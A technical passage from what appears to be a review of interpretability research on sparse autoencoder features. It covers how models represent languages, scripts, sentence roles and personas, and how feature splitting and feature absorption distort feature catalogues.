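A feature can score high for one language and also be strongly active in another. A feature with a mean activation of 9 in French and 0 elsewhere scores 9 for French. If it also has a mean of 9 in Spanish, its French score falls only to 9 − 9/9 = 8. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

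Deng and colleagues then removed the part of each activation vector along the directions of a language's top two features. The model's predictions became much worse in that language and changed little in the others. In some layers, removing both French features at once worsened the model's French predictions more than the two separate removals added together. This could mean each feature can partly compensate for the loss of the other, though a larger disturbance may also do disproportionate harm for other reasons.

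The experiment shows that the model relies on a French direction, but not that it stores French separately from ideas. If the model had a separate unit for every French word, and all those units shared a French component, removing the direction would damage them all.

The features also respond to the preceding text. In another experiment, Deng and colleagues took sentences that ended in a noun and replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. After a Spanish opening, French and Korean nouns activated the Spanish feature more than they did alone, and they activated their own language's feature less. The shift was greater in deeper layers, and greater for French than for Korean. A model needs features that use context in this way to handle "die", because the spelling alone doesn't show which language the word belongs to.

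*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter rule, called SAE-LAPE, to fifteen languages. To pass, a feature must be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in one language, and less than half as often in every other language. This would exclude the French and Spanish feature above. Only 540 of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B passed. Most were in the middle to late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers.

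This rule finds features for a language as a whole. It would reject a feature for "bridge" in French, because most French passages don't mention bridges. So 540 is not the number of ideas that have a separate feature in each language.

Some of these features have labels that are too narrow. Two Korean features have labels about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and a Thai one has a label about the word "Thailand". But a feature that is active in 98% of Korean examples must respond to more than those subjects. The team acknowledges that the labels describe the strongest examples and miss much of the ordinary activity. When it tested the labels on new text, their average precision was 0.85 but their recall was only 0.64.

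Andrylie and colleagues also used the features to identify the language of a text, by counting which language's features were active most often. For Llama, this method did slightly worse than fastText, a widely used language identifier, and much better than a similar method based on neurons. For Gemma 2, features and neurons were both broadly comparable to fastText, though weaker on some languages, so good identification does not require SAE features.

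Suppressing a language's features mainly harmed predictions in that language. Strengthening them could make the model write in it, though too much strengthening made the text incoherent. When the model wrote code with these features strengthened, comments and quoted text were in the target language, while the programming syntax stayed in English. The effect depended on the kind of text the model was writing, so the language features evidently don't determine the output language by themselves.

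### Language or script

Many of these features may be tied to a writing system rather than a language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, converted text in languages such as Hindi into Latin letters and selected the language's features again. If A is the set of features selected from the original text and B the set from the converted text, their overlap is

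|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. It was typically below 0.3, and the overlap between the converted text and English was near zero. Even leaving out the accents in romanized Hindi produced a largely different set. Shuffling the words of a sentence mattered less. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the overlap after shuffling often exceeded 0.7.

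A "Hindi" feature may thus be closer to a feature for Devanagari, the script in which Hindi is normally written. Hindi would then have a variant for each script, which could be justified because the model should continue a text in the script it is already using. The low overlap probably exaggerates the separation somewhat, because a feature that passes the selection threshold in one script and narrowly misses it in the other counts as completely different. The comparison also covers only features selected as language-specific, so the two scripts could still share features for ideas.

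*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) points out that if a feature tracks meaning, its label should hold in any language or script. Anyone who suspects that a "bridge" feature is really an English feature can easily test this by pasting a translation, and then a romanized version of that translation, into the catalogue's test box.

### The opposite of "small"

A model can use a shared representation of an idea across languages and still answer in the language of the prompt. In 2025 researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a later Anthropic model, completes prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next token should begin the answer.

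The central steps used the same groups of features in all three languages. Some features represented the size of the thing described, others represented the request for an opposite, and together they activated features for "large". Other features were specific to one language. Some responded to an opening quotation mark in French text or in Chinese text, for instance, and others promoted a particular word, such as the Chinese for "big".

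Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three, so features active in every language often differed in importance between languages.

The researchers tested this account by swapping each of its three parts:

| Features replaced | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an opposite | Request for a synonym | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
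| "Small" | "Hot" | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Language of the prompt | Another language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

The replacement features for the first two swaps came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is much stronger evidence that the languages share features than activity on translated text, because later layers used the borrowed features to produce a suitable answer. However, the synonym features needed six times their normal activation, and began to take effect at about four times. Features that the researchers left in place may have still carried the request for an opposite.

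To see how far the pattern extends, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs and on their translations, using the same overlap measure as for scripts. Translations shared more features in the middle layers than at the beginning or end of the model. The overlap was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, two pairs that don't share an alphabet.

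### An idea plus a language

A shared feature for an idea and a separate feature for a language can together select a word. Suppose "large" adds 5 to the logit of every word with that meaning, and French adds 5 to the logit of every French word:

| Next word | From "large" | From French | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| big | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| petit | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| grand | 5 | 5 | 10 |

"Grand" becomes the top prediction without any extra boost for the combination, as "Lagrangian" does after "the" in a physics paper. This arrangement also needs far fewer features than having a separate variant of every idea for every language.

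Besides such sums, Haiku uses features for particular words in particular languages, which are entries in a local code. The shared "large" features act more directly on the English words "large" and "big", while other languages depend more on the word-specific features. A model could therefore use a compositional code in its middle layers and a local one near its output.

An SAE may learn a composite feature for "large in French" even if the model represents it as a sum of "large" and "French". An intervention could test whether the model has a separate unit for the combination. One would measure how the activation vectors change between English and French for other ideas, such as "hot" and "fast", then add the average change to the vector for "large" in an English prompt. If the model adds a language to an idea, "grand" should become about as likely as it is in a real French prompt. If the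 model has a separate unit for "large in French", "grand" should be less likely than that, because the average change leaves out whatever is specific to that unit. A French answer alone wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, because a change that only makes French words more likely could produce one under either.

In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a looser version of this test on two Gemma 2 models. They compared feature activations on 1,000 English sentences with those on translations, and selected the features that differed most. Adding one feature's average difference at one layer switched the output from English to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French in up to 90% of cases. This steering worked best in the middle to late layers.

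The steered text stayed close to the original on an automatic measure of meaning, but the published examples match it less closely. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B wrote that artificial intelligence is important because it can help solve problems. The text steered into Japanese also mentioned solving problems, while the text steered into Spanish turned to the difference between humans and other animals. The language feature is separate enough that steering it can change the language and keep the topic, but these results don't establish that each idea stays intact.

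### Where the model chooses a language

If language and content are separate, the model may process them in different layers. Qian and Scherrer (*Language Defaults Before Content*, 2026) tested this on Gemma 3 4B with translation prompts. They chose sentences that the model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the activation vector at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, one layer at a time. As controls, they used a vector from a different sentence, the average over all the successful prompts, and the average difference between successful and failing prompts.

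Copying had little effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, it began to switch the output into English when the successful prompt asked for English. The vector from the wrong sentence and the average difference both worked as well as the vector from the right sentence. One vector could therefore change the output language regardless of the sentence, as an additive language signal would.

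The sentence first mattered at layer 17. When both prompts asked for English, the vector from the right sentence raised the translation's score against a reference by 1.8 points out of 100, while one from the wrong sentence lowered it by 2.4. The two signals appeared in the same order in two other models:

| Model | Total layers | Switch to English | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 |
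| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 |

The choice between closely related languages seems to come later, at about layer 24 in Gemma. The evidence for this stage is weaker, since copying switched at most 12% of outputs between Swedish and Nynorsk, a form of Norwegian, and 8% between Ukrainian and Russian. The method changes only the last token of the prompt, so it shows where information is available at that position, which may not be where the model first computes it.

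A feature catalogue captured the English signal poorly. Qian and Scherrer picked three to seven language features per layer from a Gemma dictionary of about 262,000 features, checked them by hand, then removed some and added others. These changes left the share of outputs in English at its usual 0% to 5%, whereas the copied vectors raised it to 76% to 97%. The 50 most relevant directions together accounted for only about half of the English signal at layers 15 and 16, compared with 80% at layer 13.

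For the related languages, by contrast, the top 50 features accounted for more than 90% of the difference between them, but editing those features didn't change the output language. A catalogue can therefore lack a small set of features that captures a signal affecting the output, yet have one for a distinction that has no effect where it is edited. Qian and Scherrer caution that another dictionary might represent the English signal better. Their result doesn't contradict the 90% success rate for single features, because Chou and colleagues steered out of English rather than into it and used different models.

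### The languages in the training text

The text used to train an SAE should affect which variants appear, because frequent cases get entries first. If the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet also holds for combinations of an idea and a language, it gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 live features and its training text is 90% English and 1% French. A case then needs to occur about once in 100,000 tokens overall to get an entry. That means about once in 90,000 English tokens for an English case, but once in 1,000 French tokens for a French one. The catalogue would contain fine distinctions within English and only the most common ones within French, even if the model treated the two languages alike.

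Andrylie and colleagues found signs that English features are more fine-grained than those for other languages. In the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, one English feature responds mainly to conversation and storytelling, and another to formal or factual writing. The team suspects this is because English dominates the training text of both the model and the SAEs.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English represent the features of other languages weakly or lose them altogether. To test this, it trained pairs of SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the same design and amount of text. One SAE in each pair saw equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, and the other saw only English Wikipedia. The experiment then used each SAE to steer the model into a language other than that of the prompt. These are the results at layer 14 of Gemma and layer 15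 of Llama:

| Model and task | Correct language, 21-language SAE | Correct language, English SAE | Meaning score, 21-language SAE | Meaning score, English SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, translation | 54.4% | 52.2% | 73.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemma, summaries | 48.3% | 42.9% | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| Llama, translation | 57.0% | 60.9% | 73.3 | 71.6 |
| Llama, summaries | 30.5% | 44.5% | 30.5 | 27.2 |

The meaning scores for translations and summaries are on different scales. Training on many languages improved these scores in all four rows, mostly only slightly. In Llama, however, the English SAE was better at producing the correct language. If English training had erased the differences between other languages, the English SAE should have done much worse.

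A public set of Llama dictionaries produced the correct translation language only 0.1% of the time at layer 15. The paper also attributes this failure to English-heavy training text and design choices. But its own SAE, trained only on English, reached 60.9% at the same layer, so English text can't be the whole reason.

Steering is an indirect way to study variants. The method subtracts the average feature activations in other languages from those in the target language, and adds the difference to the model's activations. This can work for French, for example, even if no feature represents French, as long as many features with other meanings add up to roughly the right direction. Training may also have been too short for rare variants to form. The paper describes a corpus of 2.1 billion tokens, but its settings of 30,000 steps with 4,096 tokens each come to only 123 million, or about 6 million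 per language.

It would be more direct to run both SAEs on translations of the same passages about bridges and count how many features each uses for the idea in each language. An SAE trained on English might have several variants of a bridge feature for English text, but represent bridges in French text with one general feature or a mixture of unrelated ones.

The mix of languages in a model's training text could also matter. Some researchers suspect that a model trained mostly on one language learns general ideas that it can reuse for others, while a model trained on a more balanced mix might learn separate versions that never merge. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models trained with different proportions of English, using a relative of the SAE that follows features across layers. It found that multilingual models use consistent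 internal circuits for equivalent questions in different languages, and that changing a few very common language features in the final layers changes the output language.

For Claude 3 Sonnet, the effects of the model's training text and the SAEs' training text are hard to separate, because the two mixtures were much alike. Still, an SAE's features can respond to kinds of input it wasn't trained on. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds to photographs of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues trained its SAE only on text.

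## The same word in different sentence roles, and whether the variants do separate work

A word can keep its spelling, language and meaning while its role in the sentence changes. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary" because John is the giver, but it would be "John" if Mary were the giver. Both versions have the same topic and nearly the same words, so the model has to represent which name has which role.

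GPT-2 small can do this task, and researchers have traced how. Most of the computation happens in the model's attention heads. A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and copies information from the tokens that match best. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others send that name and its position to the final "to", which steers the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

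Roles are harder to represent as sums than subject matter is. The sum of separate directions for "John", "Mary", "giver" and "recipient" at the final "to" would be the same whoever gave the drink, as with the red circle and the blue square. Separate directions for "Mary as giver" and "Mary as recipient" would solve the problem, as would a single direction for Mary with a different strength or sign in each role. Because a token that carries both names needs more than a plain sum of name and role, these variants are better candidates for separate features than "the" in physics.

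### A dictionary with known meanings

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used this task to compare SAEs with a reference dictionary built from labels. They labelled each prompt with the recipient, the giver and the order of the two names at the start. For each label they averaged the activation vectors of all prompts that had it, and subtracted the overall average:

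u(recipient = Mary) = average when Mary is the recipient − overall average

An activation is then roughly the overall average plus three of these vectors, one each for recipient, giver and order. To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, the team subtracted Mary's vector and added Anna's. They checked whether the model produced the same next word after this edit as it did when they inserted the activation from a real prompt about Anna.

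An earlier version of the study, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), reports that these reference edits matched the real ones more than 80% of the time, except for edits to the giver's name. The test is not very informative for that name, because changing John to Mike usually leaves the answer as "Mary". One vector for each order worked across many pairs of names, so order behaves much like a base feature, and the model doesn't seem to need a separate unit for "Mary as the recipient mentioned first".

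An SAE could still learn such units. With 200 names there are 200 × 199 × 2 = 79,600 combinations of recipient, giver and order, but the reference dictionary would need only 402 vectors. A dictionary with a feature for every combination could describe each sentence with one active feature. It would also pass an editing test that checked only whether the edit worked, because swapping that feature replaces everything about the sentence. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed, which would be all of it for the dictionary of combinations.

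### Which SAEs could control the answer

The 2024 version tested only early SAEs, which use ReLU and an L1 penalty, and concluded that they gave less control than the reference dictionary. The final version added TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, the latter of which compute whether a feature is active separately from how active it is. These newer types came close to the reference when the team changed only two features per edit. The team also tried a task in a small model trained on simple stories. In the task's prompts, a child loves an animal and a sport, and the text ends with "really loved both".

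| Training text for the SAE | Type of SAE | Task | Control over the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from the task | ReLU with L1 penalty | Giver and recipient | Clearly worse than the reference |
| Sentences from the task | Gated and TopK | Giver and recipient | Close to the reference with two changes |
| Ordinary web text | ReLU with L1 penalty | Giver and recipient | Often needed 32 or more changes |
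| Simple stories | TopK | Animal and sport | Eight changes fell short of the reference |

Public catalogues now mostly use TopK or JumpReLU SAEs, but these are trained on general text, as in the last two rows, so the good result for newer SAEs may not carry over to the catalogues. In the 2024 version, SAEs trained on web text did no better than SAEs that were trained on the task but had their directions frozen at random values.

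Someone using a catalogue also has to choose features by what they seem to mean. The newer SAEs did best when the editing method could pick any active feature that brought the activation closer to its target, and less well when the method had to pick features that matched the name or order in question.

### Ten features for one order, and few for the giver

The order of the names has only two values, but in the query vector of one name mover head, Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the task often had ten or more features for it. Each feature was active on a small subset of the sentences with the same order, and the subsets hardly overlapped. The team found no clear meaning for these subsets, even though its search included combinations of a name with an order.

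The team reproduced this splitting in artificial data with two round clouds of points. An SAE with enough features and suitable random starting weights reached a lower loss than a dictionary with one feature for the centre of each cloud, whatever the L1 penalty and even with unlimited data. This is plausibly because a feature pointing slightly to one side of a centre can fit the points on that side better. With many such features, most points can have one that fits them well, so the error falls without more features being active at once. The clouds have no subgroups, so the borders between these features come entirely from the dictionary.

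In GPT-2 small, though, SAEs trained with different random seeds or on different sentences learned order features that were more similar than expected by chance, so the team concludes that overfitting can't be the whole explanation. In a real model, the spread around each centre includes the names, so it isn't featureless noise, and different SAEs may divide it in similar ways. The team also acknowledges that a two-valued property may not belong to the sparsest description of the activations.

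The same query vector has the opposite problem with names. It encodes both the giver and the recipient, and removing either changes the model's preference between the two names by about the same amount. But at the best of 16 settings for width and penalty, the SAEs had a feature for 85% of the names as recipient and only 10% as giver. (A feature counted if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at least 0.5.) Anyone browsing that dictionary would find "Mary as recipient" but probably not "Mary as giver", and might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the giver here.

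The recipient vectors are slightly longer than the giver vectors, so they contribute more to the reconstruction error. The more the team shrank the recipient part of the activations, the more giver features the SAEs found. A small difference in length can evidently determine which role variants appear in a catalogue.

### "I" as an assistant, a robot or a dog

"I" also changes role when a chatbot plays a character. *Many Are My Names*, from August 2026, studied features of Gemma 3 4B on "I" in the model's replies, "you" in the user's messages, and the five tokens between the user's and model's turns. The model answered as its normal assistant, as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or as the narrator of a story.

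Some features were common to the assistant and all four characters, but their share fell with depth, from 24 of the 108 selected features at layer 9 to 9 of 196 at layer 22. Later layers had more features for a character's tone or subject matter, such as teaching or a dog's senses. One feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every character. Another, linked to speaking as an immersed character, was active somewhere in 4% of the assistant's samples, 45% of the teacher's and at least 97% of those for the other three characters.

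These numbers don't show how many features the word "I" has. The selection removed features that were about equally active in every setting, which would include a general feature for "I". It also required a feature to be active in at least 40% of samples at a turn boundary. That threshold comes from an allowance of about 2.5 features per concept, since 1/2.5 = 0.4. For "I" and "you", which can occur several times in a sample, the threshold was 60%. If a feature has a 40% chance of firing on each of two occurrences, its chance of firing at least once is

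1 − 0.6² = 0.64

The allowance is a rule of thumb based on the averages of 1.5 to 3 from Gemma Scope and SAEBench, because nobody had measured splitting in the SAE the study used. It works only if a concept's features divide the samples fairly evenly. If two features cover 70% and 30% of the samples, the second fails the test. If "I" had a hundred variants like those of "the", the study would probably miss nearly all of them.

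The researchers tested the selected features by adding each one's direction to the model's activations. Most tone features had a consistent effect on the assistant too, including those normally more active for a character. A variant can therefore fire more for one persona but have much the same effect on any persona. However, random directions often had consistent effects as well. At layer 9, 36 of 50 passed the study's consistency check, although most of their effects were too vague or varied to classify. Some of the real features made the characters behave more like the assistant, but none of the random directions did.

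### When two variants are interchangeable

Activations at one layer can't show which distinctions later layers use, so a better test swaps one variant for another. Let d₁ and d₂ be their directions. On a token where the first variant has activation f, replace its contribution with the same amount of the second:

x → x + f (d₂ − d₁)

If the model's later activity and predictions stay the same across many texts, the variants have the same effect per unit of activation and are interchangeable for the model. They may still fire in completely different contexts. If they do, the SAE has separated contexts that the later layers process in the same way.

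High cosine similarity is not enough to establish this. Two directions of length one with similarity c differ by a vector of length √(2 − 2c):

| Cosine similarity | Length of the difference |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |

Even at 0.9, the difference is almost half as long as either direction. A later layer could ignore it or depend on it heavily.

To test the ten order features, one would replace each with another feature for the same order, and then with one for the opposite order. If only the second swap changed the answer, the model would be using only the two-valued property, not the finer divisions. Swapping the physics and mathematics variants of "the" would probably change the prediction, because they promote different nouns. That alone wouldn't make them separate computations, since swapping two sums with different subjects would also change the prediction.

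A swap might disrupt GPT-2 small's usual mechanism without changing its answer, because backup name mover heads can take over when the main ones fail. It helps to check the attention patterns as well as the answer.

Removing a single variant is a weaker test because other variants may carry the same information, and the model may have a copy of it at another token. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names*, removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour that the researchers had already linked to it.

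### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Part of the comparison is possible without running the model on any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply a feature's vectors by the model weights that they meet:

| Vector of the feature | Weights of the model | What the product measures |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | Token embeddings | Which input tokens tend to activate the feature |
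| Direction | Output weights | Which next tokens the feature promotes |
| Direction | Query weights in the next layer | How the feature changes what its token attends to |
| Direction | Key weights in the next layer | How the feature changes the attention its token receives |

Neuronpedia's lists of promoted tokens provide the second of these measures. The attention measures are especially relevant to roles, because a name's role determines which name the name-mover heads attend to. Two variants of "Mary" could promote the same words but affect attention differently.

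To check their predictions, Liu and Deng removed features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each one, they also removed a comparison feature with a direction of similar length that was active on the same token. Removing features that the weights had linked to a few closely related output tokens changed the logit of their main token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing the comparison features changed it by about 0.1 or less. Removing features that focus a head's attention on a few targets typically changed that attention about 100 times as much as removing the comparison features did. The attention measures cover only the next layer, so they could miss a difference that matters in later layers.

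By this method, 54% of features in the Gemma dictionary strongly focus some head's attention, compared with 10% in the Llama dictionary. Liu and Deng suggest feature splitting as one reason, since the Llama dictionary is twice as wide. If a direction x has a score of s for some attention head, and two features split it into αx and (1 − α)x, their scores are αs and (1 − α)s. Both may fall below the threshold even though the model still uses x.

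This derivation leaves out the method's rescaling step. Liu and Deng rescale every direction to a standard size before computing the attention scores, so αx and x would get the same score. Splitting can still lower the scores if the parts point in different directions. For example, if x is the sum of two parts of equal length at right angles, and the head responds equally to both, each part scores about 0.71s.

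The argument also assumes that the parts are active together, whereas context variants mostly fire on different tokens. The method can also miss variants because it divides attention among all the features in a dictionary at once. A feature counts as a hub if it receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten queries that attend to it most. Four interchangeable variants would split that attention equally, so none could exceed 25% and count as a hub. In real text, usually only one of the four would be active, and it wouldn't have to share attention with the other three.

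Counting features above a threshold can therefore miss a role because that role has several variants. Comparing two variants' scores across all the heads avoids this problem, since interchangeable variants should have nearly the same scores, even if those scores are low.

### Merging features in a traced computation

Researchers who trace a model's computation on a particular prompt often merge variants to make the result readable. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* when they studied opposites of "small" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's neurons with 30 million features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what the neurons compute. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output. The companion paper *Circuit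 Tracing* describes the method.

In one prompt, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Several active features relate to Texas, and the team merged them by hand into one group. Other groups represent Dallas, capitals and the answer "Austin". The simplified graph shows the Dallas group activating the Texas group, and the Texas and capital groups together leading to "Austin".

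The team chose the groups before measuring the effects of any changes. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When the team replaced the Texas group with features for California, the model output "Sacramento". The merged group therefore kept the identity of the state, which was what mattered for this answer.

Whether two variants can be merged without losing anything important depends on the prompt. One of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues note that the legal part hardly matters for a question about a capital but could matter a great deal elsewhere. In a question about Texas courts, merging this feature with one for Texas geography might hide the step that produces the answer.

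The California swap also doesn't show that the features in the Texas group are interchangeable. One feature might produce most of the effect, or each might contribute something different. Swapping features within the group and checking whether the answer is still "Austin" would test this.

Leaving variants separate can also mislead, because if two prompts use different Texas features for the same step, the graphs seem to show two mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the amount of sharing they find between prompts as a lower bound. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes related cases where splitting kept SAEs from finding the direction that the computation used. Adding up the contributions of a group of features might recover such a direction, but the right group would be hard to identify without already knowing the computation.

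These first graphs would have only partly explained the John and Mary example, because they took the model's attention patterns as given. They could show a head copying "Mary" but not why the head attended to that name. A later update on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, added a way to break down the attention step too.

Language models can now group features. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) asked a model to group features using their descriptions. On questions about capitals, the model produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 prompts. Its groups scored as well as groups made by people on automatic measures of interpretability. But a method that relies on descriptions would probably merge two features labelled "the" even if one promotes "theorem" and the other "whereabouts".

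*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* groups features by how they respond to a set of test prompts. This depends less on labels, but it still compares when features fire rather than how they affect later layers. It could therefore separate two variants that fire in different contexts but have the same effect on later layers, whereas a grouping based on swaps would merge them.

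## General features with gaps: the first letters of words

A catalogue with many variants of a concept might also have one general feature that is active on every case. Anyone monitoring the concept could then use that feature and ignore the variants. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues looked for such features using an easily checked property, the first letter of a word.

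A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. Gemma 2 2B, for example, receives " short" as a single token and has to learn from other text that it starts with S. The model is good at naming first letters, so its activations must contain this information. The right answer is also obvious for every token.

### One feature for each letter

The team gave the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", preceded by solved examples, and recorded the activation vector at the word. For each letter, they then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and classifies the word as starting with that letter if the sum is high enough. The weights of the probe for S form a direction for "starts with S", and the probe's accuracy shows roughly how well a single direction can identify words that start with S.

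For comparison, the team used Google's Gemma Scope SAEs for every layer of the model, with about 16,000 or 65,000 features and a wide range of L0. For each letter, they picked the feature whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. Usually one or two features clearly stood out. The precision of an S feature is the share of the tokens activating it that start with S, and its recall is the share of all tokens starting with S that activate it.

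No SAE did as well as the probes. At low L0, letter features had high precision but low recall. For example, almost everything that activated the S feature started with S, but many S words did not activate it. At high L0, letter features had low precision but high recall. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

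Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found the same trade-off in artificial data with 16,384 known directions. About two-thirds of these belong to trees, in which a direction can be active only when its parent is. Low recall therefore doesn't depend on peculiarities of spelling or the labels.

Some gaps are harmless. One SAE has separate features for lowercase and capital L, and together they detect the letter much better than either does alone. Chanin and colleagues allowed for such cases by adding features to a letter's group as long as each one raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

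### The missing word "short"

In a 16,000-feature SAE for layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a "starts with S" feature, with an F1 score of 0.81. It is active on most S words but not on " short". Feature 1085 is active on that token instead, and it responds to variants of that one word, such as "SHORT".

The direction of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of 6510's. But its activation on " short" is about five times 6510's usual activation, so it adds about as much of the S direction as 6510 would have.

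The team checked whether the model uses this contribution by removing features one at a time and measuring how far the logit for S fell relative to those for the other letters. Removing 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they took the probe's direction out of 1085 and repeated the test, the effect almost disappeared, so the model was relying on the general S component inside the "short" feature.

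Chanin and colleagues introduced the term "feature absorption" for cases like this. The exception for "short" exists only in the SAE's list of features. In spelling, the model seems to treat "short" like any other S word, because the S direction is present and later layers use it.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let g be the general direction ("starts with S") and s the specific one ("short"), both of length one and at right angles. Each has strength 1 when its property is present. Every token with the specific property also has the general one, so the activation vector x can only be 0, g or g + s. Suppose the SAE moves a fraction δ of the general direction into the specific feature:

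f_general = ReLU((g − δs) · x), with direction g

f_specific = √(1 + δ²) · ReLU(s · x), with direction (s + δg)/√(1 + δ²)

When x = g, only the general feature is active and the reconstruction is g. When x = g + s, the general feature has an activation of 1 − δ, and the two contributions add up to

(1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s

The reconstruction is exact whatever the value of δ. The penalty on tokens with both properties is not:

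| δ | General feature | Specific feature | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 2 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

L1 falls steadily as δ rises, so training with an L1 penalty pushes towards full absorption. The proof in the paper leaves out the fixed length of the directions, which makes the saving look larger, from 2 to 1. Full absorption also uses one fewer active feature. When properties are independent, a composite needs an extra entry because each property can occur alone. Here "short" never occurs without S, so the composite replaces the "short" feature.

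An experiment with four artificial directions confirmed the prediction. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one could occur only together with a more common one, the feature for the common direction stopped firing when both were present. The same pattern appeared in a variant of the TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. Only a few features can be active at once in that SAE, and absorption helps by leaving room for another.

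Widening the dictionary doesn't remove this incentive. Absorption occurred in Chanin and colleagues' example even though the SAE had exactly one entry for each direction. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a different fault, in which an SAE with too few features mixes correlated directions. In small artificial examples, extra width eliminates that fault completely.

The gap can also be partial. When the strength of the general direction varied, its feature sometimes stayed weakly active:

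| General strength | Specific strength | General feature | Specific feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers are consistent with the specific feature always supplying about 0.78 of the general direction and the general feature adding whatever is missing. Weaker absorption appeared even when the specific direction occurred alone 5% of the time. The general feature's activation then fell only to 0.67 on tokens with both directions.

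### How often it happens

Chanin and colleagues counted a token as absorbed only if the probe classified it correctly, none of the letter's features activated, and a single other feature, whose direction partly matched the probe's, had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the number of such tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly. The measure is conservative because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several features absorb the letter together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt.

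Even so, they found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including their own for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated the task in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, using about 169,000 tokens and 36 SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They checked whether another feature supplied at least 40% of the letter's direction, rather than removing features. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features and an L0 of 20 to 40, the average absorption rate was 22% to 32%. No TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more exceeded 2.4%.

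A higher L0 closes the gaps at the cost of precision. These are averages over the 26 letters for four of the TopK SAEs, with a simpler measure of absorption in the third column:

| Width | L0 | Letter's tokens where only a more specific feature is active | Precision of the main letter feature | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 2% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 65,000 | 40 | 35% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 65,000 | 160 | 4% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
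| 65,000 | 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 |

In the last row, a typical letter's main feature had almost no gaps, but it no longer represented a single letter, because it was active on at least half the tokens of about nine letters.

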